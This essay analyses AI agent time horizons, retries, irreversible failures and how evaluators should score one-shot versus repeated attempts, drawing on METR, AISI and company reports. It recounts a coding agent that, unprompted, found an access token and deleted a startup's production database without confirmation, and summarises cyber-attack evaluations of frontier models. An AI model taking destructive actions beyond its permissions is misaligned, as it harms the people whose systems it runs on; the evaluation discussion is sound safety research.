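METR also tested how well each curve predicted results on groups of tasks that it had left out of the fitting. The Weibull curve did about as well as the usual logistic curve, and a logistic curve with the same slope for every model did best. These tests mostly reflect success rates far from 99%, so they cannot show which curve is right for success rates near 99%.

### What more runs could add

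A horizon describes single-run success, but the same curve can also predict pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. Suppose a user gets four independent runs and has a perfect verifier to pick out a successful one. For a 50% chance that at least one run succeeds, the agent needs a single-run success rate of only 15.9%, because 1 − (1 − 0.159)^4 is 0.5. In the ten-hour example, with a β of 0.86, the agent reaches that rate on tasks of about 69 hours, so four runs would lengthen its 50% horizon almost sevenfold.

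Some users need every run to succeed, as when a company has to make the same change to four customers' databases. The agent needs a single-run success rate of 84.1% to have a 50% chance of getting all four right. On the curve, that rate corresponds to a task length of 1.4 hours, about a seventh of the published horizon.

Both calculations assume that all tasks of a given length are equally hard for the agent. If difficulty varies, four runs add less than the first calculation predicts, because extra runs don't change the result on tasks that the agent always passes or always fails. The sevenfold increase is therefore an upper bound.

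METR's results show that an agent's success rate can vary a great deal among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded on every run for about a third of the tasks, failed on every run for about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance on each of the mixed tasks, its single-run success rate across the whole group would be 50%. With four runs per task and a perfect verifier, it would solve 65% of the tasks, whereas an agent with a 50% chance on every task would solve 94%.

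In a rough calculation, differences in success rate among tasks of the same length remove most of the apparent benefit of retries and most of the apparent penalty for requiring several successes in a row. Suppose these success rates follow a beta distribution, a common model for proportions, and vary enough that an agent averaging 50% passes about a third of the tasks in all eight runs and fails another third in all eight. If results were equally correlated at every task length, allowing four runs would lengthen the ten-hour horizon to about 17 hours, compared with 69 if runs were independent. The length at which all four runs succeed half the time would be almost six hours, compared with 1.4 if runs were independent.

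Other models show the same pattern as GPT-5. Nguyen and Fithian examined 26 models and found that in 83% of model-task pairs, the runs either all passed or all failed. If the runs had been independent and human time had determined the success rate, this would have happened in only about 60% of pairs. Even that figure is high because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given model.

With more runs, GPT-5 would still solve some of the tasks it seemed always to fail, because an agent that succeeds in 10% of runs has a 43% chance of failing all eight. But adding runs would be an inefficient way to solve them.

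Retries may help more with newer models on very long tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR's suite had 19 software tasks estimated to take people longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved four of them reliably and another ten only some of the time. Those ten are more than half of the set, whereas GPT-5 had mixed results on about a third of the tasks near its own horizon. With so few tasks, the difference could be due to chance. But a developer who could check the results would have had good reason to run Opus 4.6 several times on a task of this length.

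The developer would need a reliable verifier and a fresh copy of the environment for each run, so the four-run horizon does not apply to changing a live database that has no backup.

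## Reading the time-horizon trend

Time horizons are now growing faster than when METR introduced the measure. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In METR's update of November 20, 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months, with a 95% interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months. The update covers METR's older tasks and newer, longer ones.

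These differences compound over a year:

| Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|
| 7 months (2025 paper) | 3.3 times |
| 4.9 months (slow end of the new interval) | 5.5 times |
| 3.6 months (new estimate) | 10 times |
| 2.1 months (fast end of the new interval) | about 50 times |

The doubling time for time horizons shortened gradually. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The new estimate is about 110 days.

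Results for individual models fit the faster trend. Cotra gives Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, a horizon of about five hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, the leading horizon would have reached about 34 hours ten months later, close to the working week that Faisal reports for GPT-6 Astra. In January 2026, Cotra predicted 24 hours for the end of the year and gave a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours.

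A single model's horizon is much less certain than the trend. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model had solved most of the available tasks. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of growth at the current pace.

METR's method of timing people also affects the growth rate less than it affects the horizons. ErnestScribbler treated the human times in several different ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every task took people twice as long as METR recorded, every model's horizon would double, but the doubling time would stay the same.

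An error that grows with task length would change the trend. Suppose horizons rise from one hour to 16 hours in 14.4 months, which is four doublings of 3.6 months each. If the people METR timed on the longest tasks worked twice as fast as those it timed on short ones, the short-task group would have needed 32 hours for the 16-hour tasks. The same period would then contain five doublings of 2.9 months each. If METR instead overestimated the length of the longest tasks by a factor of two, there were only three doublings of 4.8 months each. ErnestScribbler raises the first possibility and has asked METR for the data needed to check it.

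### Two ways to lengthen a horizon tenfold

An agent can complete longer tasks by making fewer mistakes or by repairing more of them. Suppose it makes m serious mistakes for each hour that the task would take a person, and repairs a share r of them. Any unrepaired mistake ruins the task. With constant rates, the agent fails at a rate of m(1 − r) per hour, so:

50% horizon = ln 2 / (m(1 − r))

If the agent can't repair anything, r is zero and the horizon is ln 2 / m. The table shows two ways to improve an agent that starts with a four-hour horizon.

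| Agent | Mistakes per hour | Share repaired | 50% horizon | 50% horizon without repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.73 | 90% | 4 hours | 24 minutes |
| Repairs more | 1.73 | 99% | 40 hours | 24 minutes |
| Makes fewer mistakes | 0.17 | 90% | 40 hours | 4 hours |

Both improved agents have the same published horizon, and both have gained about a year's progress at the current trend. In a job where every mistake is permanent, the agent that repairs more of its mistakes does no better than the original.

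Many of the mistakes real agents make do no harm even if nobody repairs them, and METR's data do not fit a single constant failure rate. Agents have probably also improved in both ways, but a time horizon alone can't show how much each contributed.

The shape of the fitted curve also can't show whether a model succeeds by planning or by retrying. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted time horizons to models' results on Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming problems. The models ranked in nearly the same order whether the paper used METR's logistic curve or an exponential decay curve. The paper concludes that such horizons summarize results on one benchmark and do not measure how a model solves problems or why it fails.

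### What changed in failed runs

Transcripts contain more direct evidence. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later model that reasons at length, and assigned each run a main cause of failure.

| Cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated actions that had already failed | 12 | 2 |
| Gave up too early | 8 | 16 |
| Faulty reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
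| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

An agent that keeps repeating a failed command is not using the error message. The drop from 12 runs to 2 therefore suggests that o1 was better at recovering from errors. If the two models had been equally likely to fail this way, a difference this large would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time.

The rise from 4 to 6 planning failures is small enough to be due to chance, and even a larger rise would not show worse planning. The table counts only failures, and o1's failures were on harder tasks because it had solved more of the easy ones. Suppose the older model fails 80 tasks out of 100 and the newer one fails 40. If the shares in the table held, poor planning would account for about 10 of the older model's failures and 7.5 of the newer model's. Poor planning would then cause fewer failures per task, even though it made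 up a larger share of all failures.

Runs in which an agent planned badly and then recovered are missing too, because they count as successes. To measure planning, a reader would have to find the first consequential mistake in every run, successful or not, and compare models on the same tasks. Separating planning from tool choice would also help, since an agent can predict correctly what each tool does and still pick a slow one.

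The comparison also covers only older models. Nguyen and Fithian put GPT-4's horizon at about four minutes, and o1 came out in 2024, so the transcripts cannot show what produced the growth from a few hours to a working week. Some later evidence points to better first attempts, including the finding that the coding agents solved nearly as many bugs without running tests.

### Tasks with and without a quick check

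Recovering from a mistake requires noticing it. If better recovery explains much of the growth in time horizons, agents should have improved most on tasks where they can quickly see that something is wrong.

Some of agents' longest successes come from tasks where the work can be checked at any time. Cotra lists a web browser, a C compiler and a port of a large game, each of which would take one person weeks or months. A programmer can check a compiler, for example, by compiling programs whose correct output is known. In March 2026, Cotra thought agents already had a horizon of more than 100 hours on such extremely well-specified software tasks. On METR's own tasks, which have less precise instructions, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours.

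However, being easy to check did not guarantee fast progress. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that more reinforcement learning, especially on easily verified programming tasks, could bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. The trend that year was about 50% faster than the historical one, but no model came near eight hours by August.

Agents do worse when success is a matter of judgment, as when METR asked models to design AI evaluations. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review. The article suggests this is likely because of how models are trained. Reinforcement learning works well in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply to decisions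 such as which research direction to pursue.

The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available marks on average. A research plan that meets two-thirds of its requirements may still be unusable, so this score is not a success rate. A November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested six models, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

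In the research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people. The second weakness limits how much retrying can help. An agent that writes five research plans but can't tell which is best has to pick one at random, so on average it does no better than an agent that writes one.

This contrast does not prove that feedback during a run explains coding agents' success. Coding tasks usually let the developer reward success in training, let the agent see its errors as it works, and let the tester score the result automatically. Judgment tasks often allow none of these. The models may do badly on research plans because they had less useful practice in training, because they get no feedback on their mistakes during the run, or because human graders apply a stricter standard than a test program.

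A tester could separate some of these causes by keeping the task and graders the same and changing only the feedback. For example, an agent could write a research plan once without feedback and once with an expert's criticism of each draft. If it did much better with the criticism, the lack of feedback was part of its problem. If it still did badly, it probably lacked some other skill.

### Long projects made of short ones

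Longer tasks do not always require planning further ahead. Cotra argues that human work becomes easier to divide as it gets longer. Several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, because each step depends on the last, but they can build different parts of a month-long software project at the same time. If agents can reliably do 80-hour tasks, some of them could manage a much larger project by assigning its parts to others.

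Suppose a project has ten parts, and an agent has an 80% chance of completing each one. Its chance of completing all ten at the first attempt is 0.8^10, or 10.7%. Now suppose it can check its work and make up to three independent attempts at each part, each from a clean start. Its chance of completing a given part rises to 1 − 0.2^3, or 99.2%, and its chance of completing the project rises to 92.3%. The agent is no better at any single attempt, but it can now reliably finish a project ten times as long as one part.

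If the ten parts are changes to live databases without backups, the chance of success is still 10.7%.

Cotra doubts that dividing projects into parts will work completely. People on a large project benefit from understanding the whole of it, and splitting six months of work into parts that don't require that understanding might take two months. Dividing the work is planning, since the manager has to predict how the parts will fit together. A longer horizon on large projects could therefore reflect better planning of the whole project, even if agents make as many mistakes as before in each part. But managers can also revise a bad division once they see that the parts don't fit, so we can't tell from the finished project whether the first division was good.

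### What agents do inside AI companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published in September, announced that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, measured how often agents used by OpenAI's researchers succeed without human intervention. On tasks of two to four hours, the rate had risen from 23% to 46%.

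The two claims are compatible because the first includes human direction. A researcher can tell an agent that it has misunderstood the goal. This kind of feedback helped models most in the study by Yen and colleagues, where critics who knew the requirements pointed out what was missing. With such help, an agent may complete several days' work even if it fails half of its three-hour jobs without it.

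Success also varied greatly with the type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). Coding usually provides more automatic feedback than most work, so a lack of feedback can't be the only reason agents fail. Checking a training run mostly involves reading, and it may also be a shorter task than complex coding.

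The writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do. Naam compares the 80% horizons that OpenAI and Google observed in their own work with benchmark estimates for the same models. The benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam also gives a benchmark estimate of 26.7 hours for the best models on September 1, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

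Naam attributes this to how tasks are selected. Benchmark designers need tasks that a program can mark as a success or failure, so their tests contain more clear-cut work than a real job does. Naam credits METR with recognizing this problem and working on it.

Naam addresses several objections from critics in an addendum. One concerns the benchmark time horizons, which Naam estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index (a single score combining many benchmarks) rather than taking them from METR's measurements of these models. The conversion may be inaccurate, especially for tasks longer than those METR has timed. But even if it overstates horizons threefold, the gap at OpenAI would still be a factor of 11.

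Anthropic is also unlikely to be far enough ahead of both companies to close a 33-fold gap, because models from Anthropic and OpenAI share the top of Epoch's index. Naam says that Anthropic has not released comparable data and that it made METR redact the most compelling evidence from a study of its internal research, so nobody outside the company can check the size of its lead directly.

The objection about impossible tasks is more serious. Staff sometimes ask an agent for something impossible, or something it lacks the permissions or information to do, while benchmark designers try to remove such tasks. Even a modest share of tasks like these has a large effect on the 80% horizon.

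The agent in the earlier example has a 50% horizon of ten hours and an 80% horizon of two hours. If 15% of its tasks at every length are impossible, it has to solve 94.1% of the others to succeed on 80% overall. On the logistic curve, it can do that only for tasks of up to 24 minutes, so its 80% horizon falls from two hours to 24 minutes. Its 50% horizon falls proportionally less, from ten hours to 6.6. If 20% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed on only 80%, and this agent would have no 80% horizon.

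OpenAI's figures show the pattern this would produce. If the 12-minute horizon and the 46% success rate describe the same agents, a logistic curve through both gives a 50% horizon of about two hours, nearly 11 times the 80% horizon. The agents evidently fail many very short tasks but complete a fair number of long ones. Impossible requests, unclear instructions, or users who step in quickly could be the reason.

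METR and OpenAI may also count hours differently. METR uses newcomers' times, which were 5 to 18 times longer than maintainers' times on METR's own code. If OpenAI's task lengths are based on how long its own researchers would need, converting them to METR's scale would shrink the 33-fold gap to between 1.8-fold and 6.6-fold.

So Naam is right that a company can't expect an agent to work unattended for as long as its benchmark horizon suggests. But the company data are weaker evidence that agents are inherently that much less capable than the benchmarks indicate, because impossible tasks and differences in whose time is counted probably explain part of the gap.

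Naam also argues that progress on real work is slower than the benchmark trend, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far less between June and October than forecasts had predicted. But on the curve from the ten-hour example, a rise in success from 23% to 46% on tasks of a fixed length corresponds to a horizon 3.4 times as long. Both findings can be true if agents improved on long tasks but kept failing a similar share of short ones.

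The agents could retry within a run, so none of these figures measures one-shot success. When a person intervenes, it might be to prevent permanent damage or only to change the instructions.

### Equal multiples of time, unequal steps in difficulty

The horizon can double steadily without ability rising in equal steps. On the scale that Nguyen and Fithian used for METR's tasks, each additional unit of difficulty lowers the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure) by the same amount for every model.

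Their curve relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and nearly straight elsewhere. It predicted success on held-out tasks better than METR's straight line did.

Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model that moved from 4 minutes to 15 may have improved very little. The early part of METR's chart covers this range, so it makes progress look larger than it was on the difficulty scale.

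The finding is no reason to discount recent growth in the same way, because a rise from 10 to 20 hours lies well outside the flat range. Nguyen and Fithian also don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They note that this pattern is observed, since the models' release dates are not used to calculate the horizons. But their data contain few very long tasks, so the relation between time and difficulty could bend again beyond the range they could measure.

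Lewis (2026) argues more broadly in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same increase in temperature. Each measures capability indirectly and may distort it. Without such a scale, one can't say that AI is improving exponentially. On this view, the time-horizon chart shows that the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take humans, has grown exponentially, but it doesn't show that AI's ability has grown at the same rate.

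The difficulty scale doesn't separate planning from retrying either. Two tasks can have the same difficulty even if agents get one right immediately and the other only after several failures.

### From the trend to one-shot success

The trend is good evidence that agents can complete longer and longer software tasks when they are free to correct themselves. It also gives a rough upper limit on one-shot success, because an agent that fails half of its 40-hour tasks when it can correct its mistakes is unlikely to do better on the same tasks when it can't. The limit is only rough because an agent that knows its actions are final may plan more carefully.

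We can estimate when agents will be reliable enough for irreversible work if we assume that the slope of the success curve stays the same, so that the horizon at every success rate grows by the same factor. In the ten-hour example, the 99% horizon is 2.9 minutes. Reaching ten hours would take 7.7 doublings, or about 28 months at 3.6 months per doubling. METR's interval for the doubling time gives a range of 16 to 38 months.

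The slope of the time-horizon trend may change, as it would if agents improved on long tasks but kept failing the same share of short ones. Even a 99% horizon would describe an agent that can repair its mistakes. The published trend could come entirely from better repair or entirely from fewer mistakes. If it came from better repair, the 99% horizon could reach ten hours without any increase in one-shot success, whereas if it came from fewer mistakes, one-shot success would improve at the same pace as the trend.

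Measuring a second horizon would show which is closer to the truth. METR or another tester could run a matched-pair test on each new model, then fit one curve to the results with undo and another to those without. If both horizons grew tenfold in a year, agents would be avoiding more mistakes, but if only the horizon with undo grew, they would mainly be getting better at repair. Existing transcripts could give an earlier indication with less work if readers recorded the first consequential mistake in successful runs as well as failed ones.

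Companies could add evidence from real work by publishing why people intervened, how often an agent undid its own actions, and how often someone had to restore lost data. OpenAI's success rate would be much more informative about unattended work on live systems if the company separated runs that needed no repair from runs in which the agent fixed problems it had caused.

A second horizon would require new tasks, because in many of the existing ones an agent can undo any mistake. Detecting a 10-point effect of undo takes roughly 200 tasks with avoidable dead ends, as in the worked evaluation, and measuring how that effect changes with task length would take several times as many. The longest tasks are also the most expensive to write and time.

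## Choosing a score when failure cannot be undone

Nobody has yet published time horizons with and without undo, so anyone deciding whether to use an agent has to choose among existing scores. The right choice depends on what happens after a failure.

If failures do little harm and a reliable check can pick out the successes, as in much code generation, the relevant score is pass@k. It should be reported with the cost of the attempts, because almost any agent that can succeed at all looks good when k is large enough. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes a measure called "cost per success", which it credits to AISI's testing partner Irregular. This is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. In AISI's hacking tests, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens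 cost about $10 on average. An agent that succeeded in one such run out of ten would cost about $100 per success, plus the cost of checking its work.

A token limit that is very tight or very loose can raise this figure. Under a tight limit, few runs succeed, so the agent uses more tokens per success. Under a very loose one, the agent keeps using tokens after a mistake it can't recover from. AISI suggests calculating the figure at several limits to find where it is lowest.

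If the same job has to work every time, the relevant score is pass^k, with k set to the number of repetitions. An agent that runs a company's monthly payroll correctly 98% of the time has a 78% chance of getting through a year without an error. Rabanser and colleagues add that the required reliability should rise with the agent's autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to someone who reviews its work but unacceptable when it works unsupervised.

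If the agent will take one consequential action and cannot repeat it, the relevant score is the one-shot success rate. Pass@1 is the closest of the usual scores, but it may be too high if the agent could undo its mistakes during the test.

### When a failure may end all further chances

Many decisions fall between free retries and a single chance. A failed login, for example, may go unnoticed or may lock the account. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure ends all further chances with probability q. After one attempt, the agent has either succeeded or failed, and with probability (1 − p)(1 − q) it has failed but can try again from the same position. Its chance of eventual success, S, is therefore:

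S = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)S

Solving for S gives:

S = p / (p + q(1 − p))

This is the same limit as in the earlier calculation with dead ends, where each try reached a dead end with probability q(1 − p).

| Success rate per attempt (p) | q = 0 | q = 5% | q = 20% | q = 50% | q = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 69% | 36% | 18% | 10% |
| 50% | 100% | 95% | 83% | 67% | 50% |
| 90% | 100% | 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

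A small risk of permanent failure matters most for a weak agent, because it usually fails many times before it succeeds. The 100% in the q = 0 column also requires unlimited time and money. An agent with a 10% success rate needs 44 attempts for a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

The formula treats attempts as independent, with the same p and q each time. An agent that learns from its failures does better than the formula predicts. Suppose its first attempt has a 10% chance of success and every later one has 30%. With q at 20%, its chance of eventual success is 59%, compared with 36% if every attempt had a 10% chance. If q is 100%, learning makes no difference, because there is no second attempt.

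Differences between tasks have the opposite effect. An agent that has a 20% chance on half of its tasks and no chance on the others also averages 10%. With q at 20%, it eventually succeeds on only 28% of tasks, and it can succeed on at most 50% even if it can always retry. q can also change, for example when a failed break-in leads a company to watch its network more closely.

### How often a failure is permanent

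Data on real use do not give a value for q, which is a share of failures. In Anthropic's sample, 0.8% of agent actions appeared irreversible, but that is a share of all actions, successful or not. Anthropic also could not tell whether the actions had real effects, and many of the riskiest appeared to be security tests.

A person who checks an action before it takes effect can stop a mistake from becoming permanent. Anthropic estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73% of the actions, though Claude, which classified them, tended to overestimate human involvement. The figure was 67% for complex work and 87% for the simplest tasks, so the jobs that are hardest to plan may also get the least supervision.

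Whether someone can undo an action also depends on the system that carries it out, as the deletion of PocketOS's data in April 2026 showed. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane's account in Euronews (2026), the agent was doing a routine task when it decided on its own to fix a problem by deleting a database. It did this without asking for confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

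Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's database. The agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to send Railway a `volumeDelete` command. A deletion made through Railway's website could have been undone for 48 hours, but the agent used an older API, which deleted the storage immediately and made the backups appear to be gone as well.

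PocketOS started rebuilding its data by hand, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. But Railway also kept separate off-site disaster backups, and Tom's Hardware quotes Crane's announcement on April 27 that the company had recovered the data. So Railway could reverse the deletion, although the agent and its user could not.

Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, and Railway has since changed them. Deletions through the programming interface now have the same 48-hour delay. If an agent repeated the mistake today, its user could undo it, even if the agent was no better at predicting what its command would do. Lowering q this way may be easier for a company than finding an agent with a higher p. The company should then choose its score again, because a job that once required one-shot success may now allow a retry.

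### Why tests for dangerous abilities allow many attempts

Testers assessing whether a model could carry out a cyberattack usually want to know whether it can succeed at all, because an attacker may have plenty of money and need only one success. If the model fails under a tight token limit, testers can't tell whether it lacked the ability or ran out of tokens. AISI therefore argues that policymakers and developers need estimates of the most a model can do, rather than scores at one fixed budget. About 8% of AISI's hacking tasks were solvable only after it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

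*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI research in which each model had five runs per task and could submit up to 999 answers in each run. In one condition, the model was told whether each answer was correct and stopped at the first success. In the other, it was told only that its answer had been saved. In both conditions, a run on a pass/fail task counted as a success if any of its answers was correct.

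Extra submissions raised average performance across five tests of coding, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge by 6.4 to 17.3 points over the first submission. The largest gain was on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, with 25.2 points when feedback was given and 9.3 points without it.

The gains without feedback partly reflect the scoring rule. A user who receives twelve different answers still has to work out which one is right. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer instead, success rates fell on most of the tests.

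AISI's published results on simulated attacks are based on fewer attempts. In April 2026, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported on "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a person about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, each with a limit of 100 million tokens. AISI later reported that a newer version of the model completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second simulation in 3 of 10.

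Publishing the count of three successes in ten runs shows readers that the model can complete the attack and lets them estimate its single-run success rate at 30%. That estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from 7% to 65%.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes hacking tests of Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards off. Anthropic turned them off because it considers the underlying model's ability most relevant to its risk assessment. One test uses 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web programs. It awards up to 16 points for stages of an attack, from causing a crash to running any code the attacker chooses. Anthropic ran five trials per flaw in each of two conditions. The model averaged 11.80 points when it made one uninterrupted attempt and 12.61 when the scaffold prompted it to keep trying whenever it stopped early.

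Each "uninterrupted attempt" could last 300 turns, which left plenty of room for retries, so that small difference doesn't show that the model rarely needed them. In a similar test with the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 produced a working attack in 245 of 250 trials. Its single-run success rate was therefore 98%, and pass@k could hardly be higher.

No finite number of attempts can prove that a model has reached its limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability* points out that a score still rising when the budget runs out is only a lower bound. Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the 80% time horizon of leading models on AISI's hacking tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. AISI also found that extra computation helps least where feedback is weak or missing, so a large budget may add little on tasks where the agent can't check its own work.

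### When many attempts overstate the danger, and when one understates it

A score from many penalty-free attempts overstates the danger from an act the attacker can't repeat. The simulated network in "The Last Ones" had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts. Suppose a real company's network is otherwise identical, but each of the 32 steps has a 5% chance of triggering an alarm that ends the attack. The chance of finishing unnoticed is 0.95^32, or 19%, which would cut a 30% success rate to about 6%. A model that knew about the alarms might act more quietly and do better. AISI says its results do not show whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, and it plans tests with active monitoring.

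An alarm system raises q only if it can detect the attack. AISI let agents look for weaknesses in a staging environment, a separate copy of its own systems. One basic commercial alerting system flagged none of their activity as a security event.

A low one-shot score can understate the danger when an attacker has many possible targets. If an agent has a 2% chance of breaking into any one company and gets only one try at each, a single company may consider the risk small. But an attacker who doesn't care which company is breached can try 200 of them, with a 98% chance of at least one success if the results are independent. The chance could be lower if the companies all use the same defense, because the agent may fail everywhere, or if they share warnings, because the first failure may protect the rest.

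McFadyen and colleagues note that results at large budgets show what well-funded attackers could achieve, while results at small budgets are more informative about misuse by people with fewer resources. A tester should therefore report the success rate at several budgets, and say whether a failed attempt would alert anyone.

### Rehearsing a single chance

The strongest objection to one-shot tests is that an agent with only one real attempt may have been able to practice any number of times first. It can try different approaches on a copy of the system until one works, then use that approach once on the original. A test that doesn't provide a copy would make the agent look much less capable than it will be in use.

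Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of success per attempt and can make up to 20 attempts on a copy, resetting it each time. It acts on the real system only if one of them works. If a plan that works on the copy has a 90% chance of working on the original, the results are very different from those without practice:

| | Succeeds on the real system | Fails on the real system | Never acts |
|---|---|---|---|
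| No rehearsal | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| 20 rehearsals, accurate copy (90%) | 79% | 9% | 12% |
| 20 rehearsals, poor copy (30%) | 26% | 61% | 12% |

With enough rehearsal, the success rate depends almost entirely on how well the copy matches the real system. Rehearsal can also prevent damage, because an agent that never finds a working plan can leave the real system alone.

An attacker can download a browser and privately test an attack on it for as long as necessary, so a test that allows many attempts is realistic for that stage. But the attacker may get only one chance to use the finished attack against a particular person. Breaking into a company's network is harder to rehearse, because an outsider usually doesn't know how the company has arranged its machines and alarms. AISI could rehearse attacks on itself accurately because its staging environment had the same detection systems and defenses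 as the live one.

A company can often copy its own database, but the copy needs the same software version and permissions, and realistic traffic. Even then, it won't reproduce the customers who receive a mistaken email. Negotiations and financial markets are even harder to copy because other people respond to what the agent does.

Rehearsing on a copy is safe only if the agent can't reach the real system from it. TechSpot's account of the PocketOS case describes an error that should have stayed within a staging environment. The access token had such broad permissions that the agent could also delete production storage.

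When no good copy exists, a company can sometimes practice on cases where less is at stake. If it has to change 500 customers' databases, it can start with five that have tested backups. Success on those five is useful evidence only if the other 495 are similar, and five is too few to reliably reveal a fault that affects one customer in a hundred.

When feedback is scarce, an agent must also decide what to rehearse. In an assessment included in Anthropic's system card, METR concludes that AI research often provides sparser and more expensive feedback than evaluations do. METR therefore expects such research to depend more on foresight and on the ability to create one's own feedback. Mythos 5.1 remained below expert level on the METR tasks that needed the most judgment. An agent that builds a simulator to rehearse in still has to predict which details of the real system will matter, so rehearsal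 reduces the need for foresight but doesn't eliminate it.

### Whether agents know when to hold back

An agent that sometimes fails can still be safe to use if it recognizes the jobs it would fail and hands them to a person. Suppose a success is worth 1 unit, handing the job over is worth 0, and a permanent failure is worth −20. The agent should act only if its chance of success is above 20/21, or about 95%. An agent that takes every job and succeeds on 90% of them loses 1.1 units per job on average. One that takes 60% of the jobs and succeeds on 99% of those gains about 0.5 units per job, even though it completes fewer jobs.

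To show which jobs to hand over, an agent needs to be well calibrated and also to give higher confidence to its successes than to its failures, an ability Rabanser and colleagues call discrimination. An agent that states 90% confidence for every job and succeeds on 90% of them is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. The researchers found that discrimination had improved less consistently than calibration. It generally rose in recent models on τ-bench's customer-service tasks, but not on GAIA's general-assistant tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The agents gave their confidence ratings after each run, so forecasts made beforehand might be less accurate.

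Agents also have to act on their doubts, and in the industrial data tasks of Peng and colleagues, they seldom stopped when they should have. In one kind of task, an agent checks whether a measuring instrument is accurate enough before it analyzes the measurements. If the instrument fails the check, any analysis that depends on it is invalid. The researchers examined 272 decisions in which the agent had calculated the relevant check correctly and should have stopped or changed course. The agent took the wrong route in 201 of them. In 174 of those, it had calculated the check before running the analysis that the result ruled out.

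Telling the agents that they could stop helped some of them, but 12 of the 13 still made the right choice in fewer than half of the cases that called for restraint. The scoring was strict, because an agent that ran a forbidden analysis was marked wrong even if it left the result out of its report. Human experts who read a sample of the reports estimated that 47% acted on invalid evidence (interval 31% to 61%). An unnecessary calculation does no damage, so agents might be more careful before deleting a table, but the study doesn't show whether they would be.

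Agents show some signs of restraint in everyday use. Anthropic found that Claude Code, its coding agent, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stopped, it was offering a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and seeking approval before an action in 11%. But Anthropic cautions that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments. Asking more often on complex tasks also doesn't show that the agent will ask before a command that would do permanent damage.

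A tester who asks an agent for a forecast before its first consequential action can measure restraint more directly by also letting it hand the job over. The tester should count successes, permanent failures and handovers separately, so that each user can decide how much weight to give each outcome. The test also has to include plenty of jobs the agent can do, because otherwise an agent that hands over every job would get a perfect safety record without being useful.
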